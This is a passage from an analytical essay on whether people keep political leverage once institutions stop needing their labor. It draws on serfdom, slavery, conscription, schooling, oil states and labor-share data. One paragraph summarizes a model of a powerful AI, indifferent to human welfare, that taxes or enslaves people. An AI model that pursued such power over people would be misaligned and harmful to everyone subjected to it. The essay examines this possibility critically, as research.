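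Better alternatives have the opposite effect. When *u* rises, the employer has to offer more to keep the worker, settles for less effort and uses fewer guns. The worker ends up with *u* − *g*, and so gains from both the rise in *u* and the fall in *g*.

Labor scarcity can increase or reduce coercion. With fewer workers, less food comes to market and its price rises, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers have more reason to coerce. But towns and free farms are also short of workers, so wages there rise and running away becomes more attractive. Coercion increases if scarcity raises the value of what workers produce for the coercive employer more than it raises the value of their alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that after the Black Death the alternatives improved more in western Europe, which had many towns. In the east, towns were few and weak, and western buyers were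 pushing up the price of grain.

They offer this as a plausible reading of the history and don't test it, but two later studies support parts of it. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, collected thousands of records of what serfs owed on Estonian manors and compared manors that three plagues between 1605 and 1712 had hit to very different degrees. The last of these plagues killed an estimated 57% of Estonia's population. Lords demanded more labor from the survivors where more people had died, and the increase was larger where serfs had fewer alternatives. Deaths seem to have been close to random locally, which strengthens the case that the labor shortage caused the coercion.

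Klein and colleagues compared Bohemian villages in 1757, all under the same laws, and found more forced labor where there was more land per worker. They call the effect neither huge nor trivial. Klein and Ogilvie reach the same conclusion in another version of the work, which covers 11,349 villages. Estonian and Bohemian lords already had the legal power to coerce, so these studies show that labor scarcity makes serfdom harsher where it exists, not that it creates serfdom.

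### Slavery

Slavery is the extreme case. A plantation owner in the American South depended on slaves for almost everything he sold. In the formula, *V* was high and *s* was low, but the law and armed patrols kept *c* low for any one owner. Terror and the threat of sale also made it very hard for slaves to act together.

Owners did spend on slaves, as Olson's ruler does on his subjects, because starving slaves picked less cotton. Some economic historians have estimated that slaves received food, clothing and shelter worth nearly as much as a comparable free worker's income. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer who demands very high effort may pay quite a lot for it and still leave the worker far worse off than a free person, because the worker accepts the terms under threat of violence. Material provision is therefore a poor measure of how well an institution serves people who cannot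 leave.

It might seem that slavery would end once free workers became more productive. Domar explains why this isn't enough. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 60, while a slave produces 80 and costs 20 to keep. The free worker produces 20 more but costs 40 more, so the owner keeps the slave. If technology makes free labor still more productive, it may also raise free workers' wages, and the comparison needn't change. (Abolition came about partly for moral and political reasons, which need separate treatment.)

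Domar thought economic forces would end slavery more reliably in a poor society with a growing population. There, wages eventually fall to subsistence, and a free worker costs little more than a slave. Owners then have no reason to own people, who "become free provided they stay poor". Losing economic value would therefore remove the reason for some of the worst things institutions have done to people, since an institution that doesn't need their labor has no reason to force them to work. Being left alone is better than slavery, but it doesn't provide anyone with food or land.

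In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI far more powerful than any government and indifferent to human welfare. Thompson argues that a patient AI will tax people instead of plundering them, since plundered people produce less. Even an AI with no long-term stake in people might pay them in advance, because it can't steal goods that nobody has made yet, and people could threaten to produce only enough for themselves.

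That threat works because the AI in this part of the model can seize goods but cannot force people to make them, whereas slave owners could do both. Thompson considers enslavement and replies that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education whenever these raised output. This reply uses the same reasoning as the spending model, so it is also weak when people's output hardly matters. Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI that needs nothing from them to limit the damage it does to them, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

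Drago and Laine's proposal to keep people economically relevant would preserve the need for human work. Whether people could use that need to secure decent treatment would depend on whether they could refuse to work. Medieval serfs could refuse when they could reach a town that wouldn't send them back.

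## Soldiers, schools and the refusal of orders

Serfs had leverage when they could run away. Soldiers have more direct leverage, because a state that drafts people also arms them, and a conscript who won't fight is little use in battle. Rulers who wanted large armies therefore had a reason to care what ordinary people thought of them.

### Mass armies and rights

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war forced European rulers to bargain with their subjects. In his account, rulers needed men, food and money to fight their rivals, and taking these from the population provoked resistance. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, and these concessions limited what rulers could do in later wars.

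Tilly explains in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* that revolutionary France gave the vote to wage earners without property in 1792, largely on the ground that men liable for military service should help choose the government they risked their lives for. The Republic's call for more troops the following spring still set off revolts. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd shouted that people should kill the "patriots" who were sending citizens to their deaths. The authorities sent at least 200 National Guards and made the villagers pay for them.

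Tilly doesn't claim that this bargaining always led to democracy. He rates states on four scales: how many people count as citizens, how equal those citizens are, how far the government must consult them, and how well they are protected from arbitrary treatment. In his account, recruiting a large army at home directly favors only broad citizenship. Protection from arbitrary treatment depends more on alliances between classes and on civilian control of the army, though he thinks both also grew partly out of preparations for war. A state that scores high on the first two scales and low on the others is what Tilly calls a populist dictatorship.

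The need for millions of soldiers was also fairly short-lived. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) compiles army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to feed itself largely from the land it marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. Much later, precision weapons let states destroy distant targets with far fewer people.

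To test this explanation, Onorato and colleagues compared each country with itself before and after certain dates, using 443 country-years of war. In a 2013 working-paper version, they estimate that wartime armies were about 2 million larger after 1859, when France first made serious use of railways in a war. The share of the population under arms rose by about 2 percentage points. After 1970, around the time modern cruise missiles arrived, armies shrank by about 1.2 million and the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859. They found no clear jump after the French Revolution, which doesn't fit well with the idea that nationalism created the mass army. However, there were few great-power wars after 1970, and the two world wars account for much of the earlier rise.

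### What the rich paid

If mass armies gave ordinary people leverage, the rich may have had to pay higher taxes. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) recorded the top income tax rate in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Their models compare countries that mobilized for mass warfare with countries that didn't, and control for worldwide changes in each five-year period. Mobilization raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. Giving all men the vote had no clear positive effect. Their earlier study of inheritance taxes, *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, reached much the same conclusion.

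In Britain, someone earning £10,000 a year paid 8% of it in tax in 1913 and 42.5% in 1918. For someone earning £100, the share rose from 5.4% to 9.9%. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, the labor movement demanded "conscription of wealth" as well, and in July the government introduced an income tax.

Scheve and Stasavage think fairness drove these changes, because people more readily accept that the rich should pay more when the state sends poor men to the front. In *Taxation as Compensation*, the law professor Daniel Hemel instead emphasizes bargaining power, arguing that the poor and middle classes supplied most of the soldiers and could demand more in return when armies needed so many. The tax figures fit both accounts, but neither easily explains why the top American rate stayed above 90% for more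 than a decade after the Korean War armistice. One possible reason is inertia, which would mean that people can keep a concession, at least for a while, after losing the leverage that won it.

Soldiers' leverage may also have depended on other institutions. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's two models, mobilization raised top tax rates by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by almost nothing elsewhere. In their other model, the gap was much smaller and could be due to chance. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only where the rich lack the economic resources to block them. This is some evidence against treating votes and military usefulness as separate protections, since each may protect people more when they have both.

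### War and the vote

The timing of many suffrage reforms looks like a trade of votes for military service. A Scholars Strategy Network brief on American voting rights lists extensions of the vote to men without property around the Revolution and the War of 1812, to Black men after the Civil War, and to eighteen-year-olds during the Vietnam War, when people argued that anyone old enough for the draft should be able to vote. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue that conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain, so a ruler who needs a mass army has to offer them a stake in the country.

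The statistical evidence is less clear. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues find a link between conscription and democratization in worldwide data, but describe it as complicated. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) find some evidence that war triggered suffrage reform in Europe, and stronger evidence that the threat of revolution did, which is a different kind of leverage.

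The soldier's bargain does not easily explain women's suffrage, because armies conscripted men. Yet *War and the political zeitgeist* (Hicks 2013) finds that countries which fought external wars in the twentieth century were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards. Women's wartime work may have given them leverage of their own, or war may simply have disrupted the existing political order. War can also crowd out reform. *One Question at a Time* (Calder 2024) found that US towns with more Civil War casualties were less likely to petition for women's suffrage after the war.

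### Dictatorships with mass armies

Many rulers raised huge armies without conceding democracy. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813, Russia in 1874 and Communist China in 1953. Napoleon drafted tens of thousands of men every year, as *Drafting the Great Army* describes, and his main obstacle was draft dodging. Onorato and colleagues find that democracies put a larger share of their people in the military, but not that democracies had larger armies.

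Some of these regimes did offer their soldiers something. The Chinese Communists' army fought in the 1940s after land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that elites who needed mass armies provided public goods and took less for themselves, but also tried to make their populations more alike and more attached to the nation. A ruler can get people to fight with land, services, propaganda, fear of punishment or votes, and votes are usually the option a dictator least wants to use.

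### Who wanted mass schooling?

Schooling is the standard example of a benefit given to people because those people are useful. In *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue that factory owners came to support public education out of self-interest. Early factories could manage with unskilled workers, but as production became more complex, owners earned more from their machines when educated workers ran them. Their evidence comes from votes in the British Parliament on the Education Act of 1902, which extended public secondary schooling. Members from areas with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support the Act.

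One difficulty is that the benefits of a national school system take decades to arrive and are spread so widely that an individual industrialist might see little of them, as von Knebel (2026) notes in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of explanations for democracy's rise. The idea fits a government, or employers who act together, better than a factory owner thinking about next year's profits.

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan raises a more serious difficulty about timing. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), she uses data on 109 countries over about 200 years and finds that state-controlled primary schooling appeared on average about a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries that democratized, most children had access to primary school before democratization, which by itself did little to raise enrollment. Prussia ordered compulsory schooling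 in 1763, when it was still overwhelmingly rural, whereas England, the first industrial country, began building a national system of elementary schools only in 1870.

This doesn't yet show why autocrats built schools, since they might also have wanted skilled workers. Paglayan's follow-up, *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), argues that they often wanted obedience. Primary schooling expanded after civil wars in Europe and Latin America. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the government built up schooling in the provinces that had rebelled, to teach respect for authority. Kulveit and colleagues cite this article to support the view that public education was a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. It supports that view only in a grim sense, because the state needed these citizens not to revolt.

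Galor and Moav could still be right about later and more advanced schooling, but the fear of disorder seems to explain primary schools better than the demand for skills does.

### When soldiers refuse

A ruler can't personally arrest thousands of people or clear a city square. Other people have to carry out the order, and each person in the chain can refuse, delay or look away. A few refusals rarely matter, but the risk of running out of people who will obey constrains the ruler. That risk depends on how many people the task requires and how quickly refusal spreads.

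On February 26, 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on crowds protesting over bread and the war in Petrograd, then the Russian capital. The next morning they refused to fire again, killed their commander and went to other barracks to bring out more troops. Most of the garrison soon joined them. An expedition that Tsar Nicholas II sent from the front turned back without retaking the city, and he abdicated on March 2. Russia had millions of soldiers, but the tsar couldn't get enough of them to act for him in Petrograd.

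On May 18, 1989, Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. When other units tried to enter the city a few days later, crowds blocked them and they withdrew. China's leaders replaced Xu, who later went to prison, and brought in troops from several parts of the country. On the night of June 3–4, these troops shot their way through the city, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. Xu's army took part under other officers.

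Civilians who own guns are a poor substitute for soldiers who refuse orders. Von Knebel reports little correlation between armed citizens and democracy, citing Libya, which had about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. Soldiers' discretion can also harm the public, since armies sometimes use it to seize power.

### What automation changes

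States already had less need for mass armies before AI was useful for much. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, and eighteen-year-olds kept the vote after the draft ended two years later. But high top tax rates, another concession, fell in many countries over the following decades, which Scheve and Stasavage attribute partly to wartime arguments about sacrifice having faded. These cases are weak evidence about full automation, because states still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

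Some earlier rulers also avoided depending on their own people. About half of the seventeenth-century Dutch army was foreign. Tilly describes modern states that got their weapons and training from a foreign patron. Their rulers never had to bargain with the population for the means of war, and their armies easily overpowered every other institution. A government that buys automated weapons could end up in a similar position, except that power might go to whoever controls the software instead of to the officers.

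The weapons in use so far automate parts of a soldier's job. Naval guns such as the American Phalanx have long been able to shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and Israel's Harpy drone finds and attacks radars by itself. By 2025, some drones in Ukraine could steer themselves to the target their operator had chosen, even after jamming cut the connection. Yet the war still required huge numbers of soldiers, and Ukraine lowered its minimum mobilization age from 27 to 25 in 2024. In policing, London's Metropolitan Police and many Chinese forces use facial recognition to pick wanted people out of crowds, but officers still make the arrests.

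So far, no force can hold a city or break up a protest without soldiers or police. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it early, and they note that AI systems, if governments can control them, won't challenge an order out of personal conviction. Von Knebel also worries about military automation, but ranks it as a contributing threat to democracy, behind the automation of labor and rising inequality.

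Automation could weaken soldiers' power to refuse orders long before it replaces all of them. Suppose a ruler has 200,000 troops and needs 20,000 of them to put down an uprising. If 95% refuse, only 10,000 remain and the operation fails. If machines let 200 operators do the same work, the ruler succeeds even if 99% of the troops refuse, and can choose the operators for their loyalty. Engineers and maintenance crews could still refuse, and developers might build AI systems that reject unlawful orders, but the ruler would need far fewer people to agree.

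The effect on schools depends on why governments run them. If the purpose is to produce skilled workers, Drago and Laine's worry about funding applies. If it is to prevent revolt, governments have a reason to keep schools open as long as revolt is dangerous, even when nobody needs the graduates. Automated policing could remove that reason too, or governments could keep schools that teach little besides obedience.

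## Taxpayers and the evidence from oil states

A government that automates its army and police still has to pay for them, and may need millions of taxpayers to do it. It needs those taxpayers much less if its money comes from an oil field or a handful of AI companies. Oil states are probably the closest we have to a government funded by AI, so they are the best available test of Drago and Laine's argument.

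### Why tax collectors bargain

Olson's ruler has a reason to make his subjects productive, but they would rather not pay him. They can hide income, move away or work less, and chasing them is expensive. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argues that rulers therefore seek "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people choose to pay, though the state punishes those it catches refusing. People comply more readily when they trust the ruler to keep promises and believe that their neighbors are paying too. A ruler can save on enforcement by providing services and accepting limits on his power.

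Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that governments make better offers to taxpayers whose assets can move. Suppose landowners and merchants each have 100 to tax, and the government wants 20% from both. It can collect 20 from the landowners without their cooperation because they can't move their land. The merchants can hide half of their goods or ship them abroad, so without their cooperation the government collects only 10. It would therefore give up as much as 10 to get the merchants' cooperation, and nothing to get the landowners'. Bates and Lien had the rise of European parliaments in mind, but their model implies that a say in government goes to whoever can escape the tax, which may be a small group.

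Historians disagree about whether parliaments began this way. A Scholars Strategy Network brief argues that coercion came before bargaining in England, and that representative government developed there because the Crown was strong enough to extract large sums from its richest subjects, partly through forced loans and seizures of property.

Evidence from outside Europe is more favorable to Levi. Blanton and Fargher (2009), in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, coded 30 states, including classical Athens, Ming China and the Lozi kingdom in southern Africa, by their rulers' sources of revenue. Rulers who relied at least partly on taxing the general population provided more roads, water supplies and other public goods than rulers who relied mainly on their own estates, conquest or control of trade. They also tended to face more checks on their power, but public goods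 and checks on the ruler were only weakly correlated. Blanton and Fargher found mixed results for people's ability to leave, which should matter a great deal in Bates and Lien's model. It's also hard to tell from 30 cases whether taxes led to services or whether people tolerated taxes from rulers who already served them.

### Two experiments on taxes and political demands

In 2016 a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo began collecting property tax door to door in the city of Kananga, where almost nobody had paid it before. It randomized the rollout across 356 neighborhoods. Collectors registered property owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the neighborhoods they visited, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% in the others.

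Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), then recorded who attended the government's town hall meetings or submitted a form evaluating its performance. About 16% of people in the untaxed neighborhoods did at least one of these, and the campaign raised this share by 5 percentage points. Taking part cost the average participant roughly a day's household income in fares and lost time. Weigel measured participation about eight months after the collectors' visits, on average, and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

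Registration predicted participation in the taxed neighborhoods, but payment did not. At the meetings, many people demanded better services in exchange for paying in the future. One complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" This looks like bargaining, but people who had already paid also came, and they had nothing to withhold until the next bill. Some residents may have come because the campaign convinced them that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth talking to.

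Weigel's experiment shows that taxation made people demand more, but it did not test whether the province gave them more. The tax supplied just under 5% of provincial revenue, so a threat not to pay it would have put little pressure on the provincial government.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, studied whether people care less about public money that doesn't come from their own taxes. The experiment involved 1,863 people in Blora, a poor Indonesian district that expected a windfall from oil and gas. Participants in the "tax" group earned 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, and paid 4,000 of it as a simulated tax. The "windfall" group earned 10,000 rupiah, kept all of it, and saw a demonstration in which most of the district's revenue came from the central government and natural resources.

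*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012), an earlier version of the paper, gives the detailed results. In the tax group, 81% wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76% in the windfall group. But the two groups were equally likely to walk to a mailbox and return a postcard giving their opinion of the government.

Half of each group also learned that only about 30% of the budget went to programs and services for citizens, rather than the 55% people had guessed. Among participants who weren't told this, the tax group was about 6 points more likely, on balance, than the windfall group to use the postcard to demand better performance. Among those who were told, the two groups were equally critical. Apparently, people can resent a government's waste without paying for it, as long as they know about it. A free press might therefore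 keep citizens interested in the budget of a government funded by AI income, though they would still have no tax payments to withhold.

### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Scholars of the Middle East had long argued that oil money let governments there do without democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) gathered their explanations and tested the claim worldwide. One explanation is that governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously on their supporters, so fewer people demand a say. Oil money can also pay for larger security forces. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes, such as wider education and more specialized jobs, that seem to help produce democracy elsewhere.

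The country histories that Ross reviews only partly support the explanation about taxes. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, pressure for representation grew in the 1980s after foreign aid and remittances fell. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy, though heavy taxes had led to revolts.

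Ross's data covered 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after Ross accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population and several other factors. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for agricultural exports. That fits the theory fairly well, because mining needs few workers compared with farming, and governments can capture much of the profit from it, while farm income usually goes to private sellers.

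The weakness of this method is that oil states differ from other countries in ways nobody can fully measure. If the Gulf monarchies would have been autocratic without oil, a comparison with Denmark wrongly blames oil for their politics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dealt with this by comparing countries with their own past, using data that reach back to 1800. In simplified form, they estimated

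*D<sub>ct</sub> = βR<sub>ct</sub> + α<sub>c</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>ct</sub>*

where *D* is how democratic country *c* is in year *t*, *R* is its reliance on natural resources, and *α*, *δ* and *ε* do the same work as in the equation for democracy and growth. A resource curse would make *β* negative. Haber and Menaldo found no such effect, and many of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy. Latin America offers some support for them. As *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* notes, Thad Dunning found that the region's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their peers, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratize if they had oil.

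Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil's effect had not been constant since 1800. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized their oil industries while prices were rising sharply, and began to collect that profit themselves. If oil had no effect for 170 years and a large effect for the next 30, the average over the whole period would be close to zero. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing the effect to change over time, and found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after the 1970s.

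This reply is fairly convincing, because the theory predicts an effect only where the state itself receives the money. It isn't decisive, though, because researchers who look for a break in the data after seeing an unwelcome average are more likely to find one, and the later period contains few independent cases. Several Gulf monarchies also had powerful foreign allies who wanted them to stay in power.

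Oil income probably helps existing autocrats survive. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

### Windfalls in Brazilian towns

Comparing towns within one country removes many of the differences that complicate the worldwide studies. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels compared Brazilian municipalities with different levels of oil output, which earns them royalties. Oil-rich municipalities collected more revenue and reported a matching increase in spending on public services. But household incomes, infrastructure and services improved much less than the reported spending should have allowed, if at all. Mayors of municipalities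 with very large oil output also faced more allegations of lawbreaking in press reports and federal police records.

In *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues studied federal transfers to Brazilian towns. The formula for these transfers jumps at certain population sizes, so a town with 10,189 residents was entitled to more than a town with 10,188, though the two should otherwise be much alike. The study measured corruption using federal audits of towns chosen by lottery. A 10% increase in transfers raised the incidence of corruption by several percentage points and the mayor's chance of reelection by about 4 points. It also attracted less educated challengers. The researchers explain these results with a model in which a bigger budget lets a mayor steal more and still provide enough to satisfy voters.

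These results count against the expectation that elections alone will keep a windfall-funded government honest. But they concern what happens when officials receive extra money, and officials can receive extra money while still needing taxpayers. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* found that Indonesian districts with resource windfalls spent more without lowering local taxes. Some of the disappointing results could also reflect the instability of the income, since officials may hesitate to hire teachers or build clinics with oil money that could vanish next year.

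### Gulf citizens and the people who work for them

Some AI writers describe oil states as if their citizens were nearly all destitute. The token tax proposal in *Position* includes the claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia, which the World Bank classes as a high-income country, and for Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. (Venezuela is a better example, although it spent decades as a comparatively rich democracy before its economy collapsed.)

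*The Intelligence Curse* is more careful, and takes these Omani figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. They compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year, and had also spent decades under a single autocrat. Deaths among young children in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 per thousand to 109 over the same period. Neither ruler needed much tax from the population, so the need for taxpayers can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did from a left-wing rebellion in the Dhofar region that lasted until the mid-1970s.

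Citizens of the other Gulf monarchies are also generally well provided for. They pay no personal income tax, receive free schooling and health care, and can often get a government job, but they have little control over who governs them. Kuwait had the region's strongest elected parliament until its emir suspended it in 2024. This is close to what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment, without absolute disempowerment.

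The Gulf states show that governments don't always neglect people whose taxes they don't need. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that participation is necessary, because Gulf citizens also staff the ministries, the police and much of the armed forces, and the rulers need at least their acquiescence. Citizens are also cheap to look after because there are so few of them. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen.

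Most of the other residents are migrant workers, and these economies could hardly run without them. Under the *kafala*, or sponsorship, system, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer, who traditionally could also stop them from changing jobs. Several Gulf states have loosened these rules, but migrants still report unpaid wages, confiscated passports and dangerous heat. In 2022 the head of Qatar's World Cup organizing committee said that 400 to 500 migrants had died working on projects connected to the tournament.

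Citizenship has protected people in the Gulf far better than usefulness has, and the leverage formula helps explain why being needed did so little for these workers. Their labor is very valuable as a whole, but recruiters can replace any one of them with someone else from a poor country, and the threat of deportation makes strikes easy to break.

### Norway had democracy before it had oil

Norway had parliamentary government by 1884, gave all men the vote in 1898 and gave women the vote on equal terms in 1913. Its first major oil discovery came in 1969, so the people who decided what to do with the money already had to answer to voters, courts, newspapers and strong trade unions. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves much of its oil income in a national fund. *The Intelligence Curse* puts the fund's value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The government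 normally spends only the fund's expected return, through the national budget, whereas Alaska pays part of its oil fund's earnings directly to residents.

The order of events suggests that institutions built while a state needs its people can survive a great deal of unearned income. Norway still needs its people, so it can't show whether those institutions would survive if it didn't. Ross calculated that fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's GDP in 1995, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. Drago and Laine put oil at about 30% of Norwegian state revenue and 75% of Saudi revenue. Norwegians still work, pay high taxes and belong to unions, so they have kept most of the leverage that oil was supposed to take away.

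### How well the oil analogy fits AI

The analogy fits government revenue best. A few large companies could come to supply most of a state's income, and the state could collect it without persuading millions of people to cooperate. Rich countries are still a long way from this. *The Intelligence Curse* notes that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. AI might also take longer to erode the tax base than the analogy suggests. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that in twelve industrialized countries, automation that reduces labor's share of income would still raise average wages. But they warn of resource-curse politics if workers own little of the capital.

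In other respects the two cases differ, and the differences don't all point the same way:

- Oil states still need people as soldiers, police, officials, engineers and construction workers. AI could eventually replace many of these people too, so oil states probably understate how little leverage citizens might have left.
- Oil runs out and its price swings, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 program is an attempt to do this. A state that lives on AI income would have less reason to prepare for a time when it needed its people again.
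- The threat of revolt seems to have won Omanis their welfare state. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and drones to make such threats much weaker.
- Many of the countries that AI would enrich are already democracies with working tax systems, as Norway was in 1969. If oil mainly keeps autocrats in power, these countries have better prospects than the average oil state, and China has worse ones.
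- An oil field can't leave the country. AI companies can move profits to low-tax jurisdictions by transferring ownership of their software, as *Position* points out, and can build their next data center elsewhere.

The last difference matters because it affects who bargains with the government. In Bates and Lien's model, governments defer to taxpayers whose assets can move. A government that depended on AI companies for its revenue would have good reason to consult those companies and little reason to consult anyone else.

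## Workers, the labor share and political responsiveness

Most people have little to offer an institution apart from their work. Their wages also pay for most of what they buy and much of what they owe in tax, so if AI took over their jobs, they would matter less as customers and taxpayers too. Participation through work protects people only if workers are economically important and that importance makes governments listen to them. Economists have good data on what workers earn, which is at least related to their economic importance. There is much less evidence on whether that importance makes governments listen.

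### Measuring the labor share

The labor share is workers' total pay divided by total output:

*λ = wL/Y*

Here *w* is average pay per hour, including benefits, *L* is the number of hours worked and *Y* is output. Most of the difficulty in measuring the labor share comes from the self-employed. A plumber with a van earns partly from working and partly from owning the business, but the accounts show only the total. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, recalls that his small income as a self-employed musician felt like wages, but he finds it harder to classify the income of someone who owns a legal or medical practice.

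Suppose an economy produces 100. Employees work 80 hours and earn 50, the self-employed work 20 hours and take home 15, and the other 35 goes to owners of capital. The labor share is 50% if only employees count, and 65% if all self-employment income counts as pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. Under that assumption, 12.5 of their 15 counts as pay, and the labor share is 62.5%.

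By this method, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share at 53.0% of American nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share had stayed around 63% through the late twentieth century, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

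Counting only employees gives lower figures but the same direction. Their pay fell from 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported, and to 49.6% a year later, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If that continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees got less than half. (The Commerce Department revised its accounts in September 2026, so the drop over the last year may be partly a change in the data.)

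Elsewhere the decline is smaller or absent. The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* reports that the world's labor share fell from 53.0% of GDP in 2015 to 52.6% in 2025, a drop worth $196 a year per worker after adjusting for price differences between countries. The share rose in Central and Southern Asia. These figures come from the International Labour Organization, whose measure includes the labor income of the self-employed, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains. In eleven other rich countries that Autor and Kausik study, the average share rose very slightly between 1995 and 2021.

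The stable 60% labor share that Kulveit and colleagues describe was therefore a reasonable summary of the United States until about 2000, but it no longer is. The official figure of 53% isn't directly comparable with 60%, because it leaves out government, nonprofits and owner-occupied housing. But that same series has fallen by about ten percentage points in 25 years, mostly before AI could do much paid work.

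### Why the American share fell

Autor and Kausik list economists' main explanations for the fall in the labor share: new technology, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. These affect workers' leverage differently. A firm can lower the labor share by automating half of its work or by using its market power to hold down pay, but only automation reduces the number of people it needs.

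Some of the decline in the labor share is an effect of tax law. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) studies the corporate sector, where the labor share fell from 62.9% to 57.9% over about 40 years. A 1986 tax reform gave many owners a reason to run their companies as "pass-through" businesses, whose profits appear on the owners' personal tax returns, and to take their income as profit instead of salary. Among 183,000 companies that switched to one such form between 2000 and 2012, reported pay fell by more than 2% of sales in the year of the switch and reported profit rose to match, although the owners presumably went on doing the same work. Many law firms, consultancies and other businesses that spend heavily on labor also organized as partnerships, which the corporate figures leave out. Correcting for both changes removes about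 a third of the decline, and all of the remaining decline has happened since the early 2000s.

Bernstein accepts this correction and thinks the rest reflects workers' weak bargaining power. Low unemployment used to raise the labor share because employers had to compete for workers, but recently the share has fallen even with unemployment low. Liberty Street Economics presents the latest drop as less alarming. It finds that the fall since the pandemic happened within industries, as earlier falls did, and that its timing resembles business cycles before 2000, when the share recovered late in an expansion. But the share recovered little in the two expansions after 2000, so a rebound this time is far from certain.

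ITIF (2026), a think tank that generally favors new technology, raises a different objection. It points out that companies kept most of the growth in their profits for reinvestment. Between early 2015 and early 2026, dividends and interest payments grew by 52%, while the income of households and government grew by 72%. So shareholders haven't received most of the gains in cash, but they still own the companies that kept the money. The objection is therefore a weak reply to the worry that income is moving from labor to capital.

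### Higher pay from a smaller share

Wages can rise even when the labor share falls, because pay per hour equals the labor share times output per hour. Someone who produces $100 an hour and gets 60% of it earns $60. If automation raises output to $130 and cuts the share to 50%, that person earns $65.

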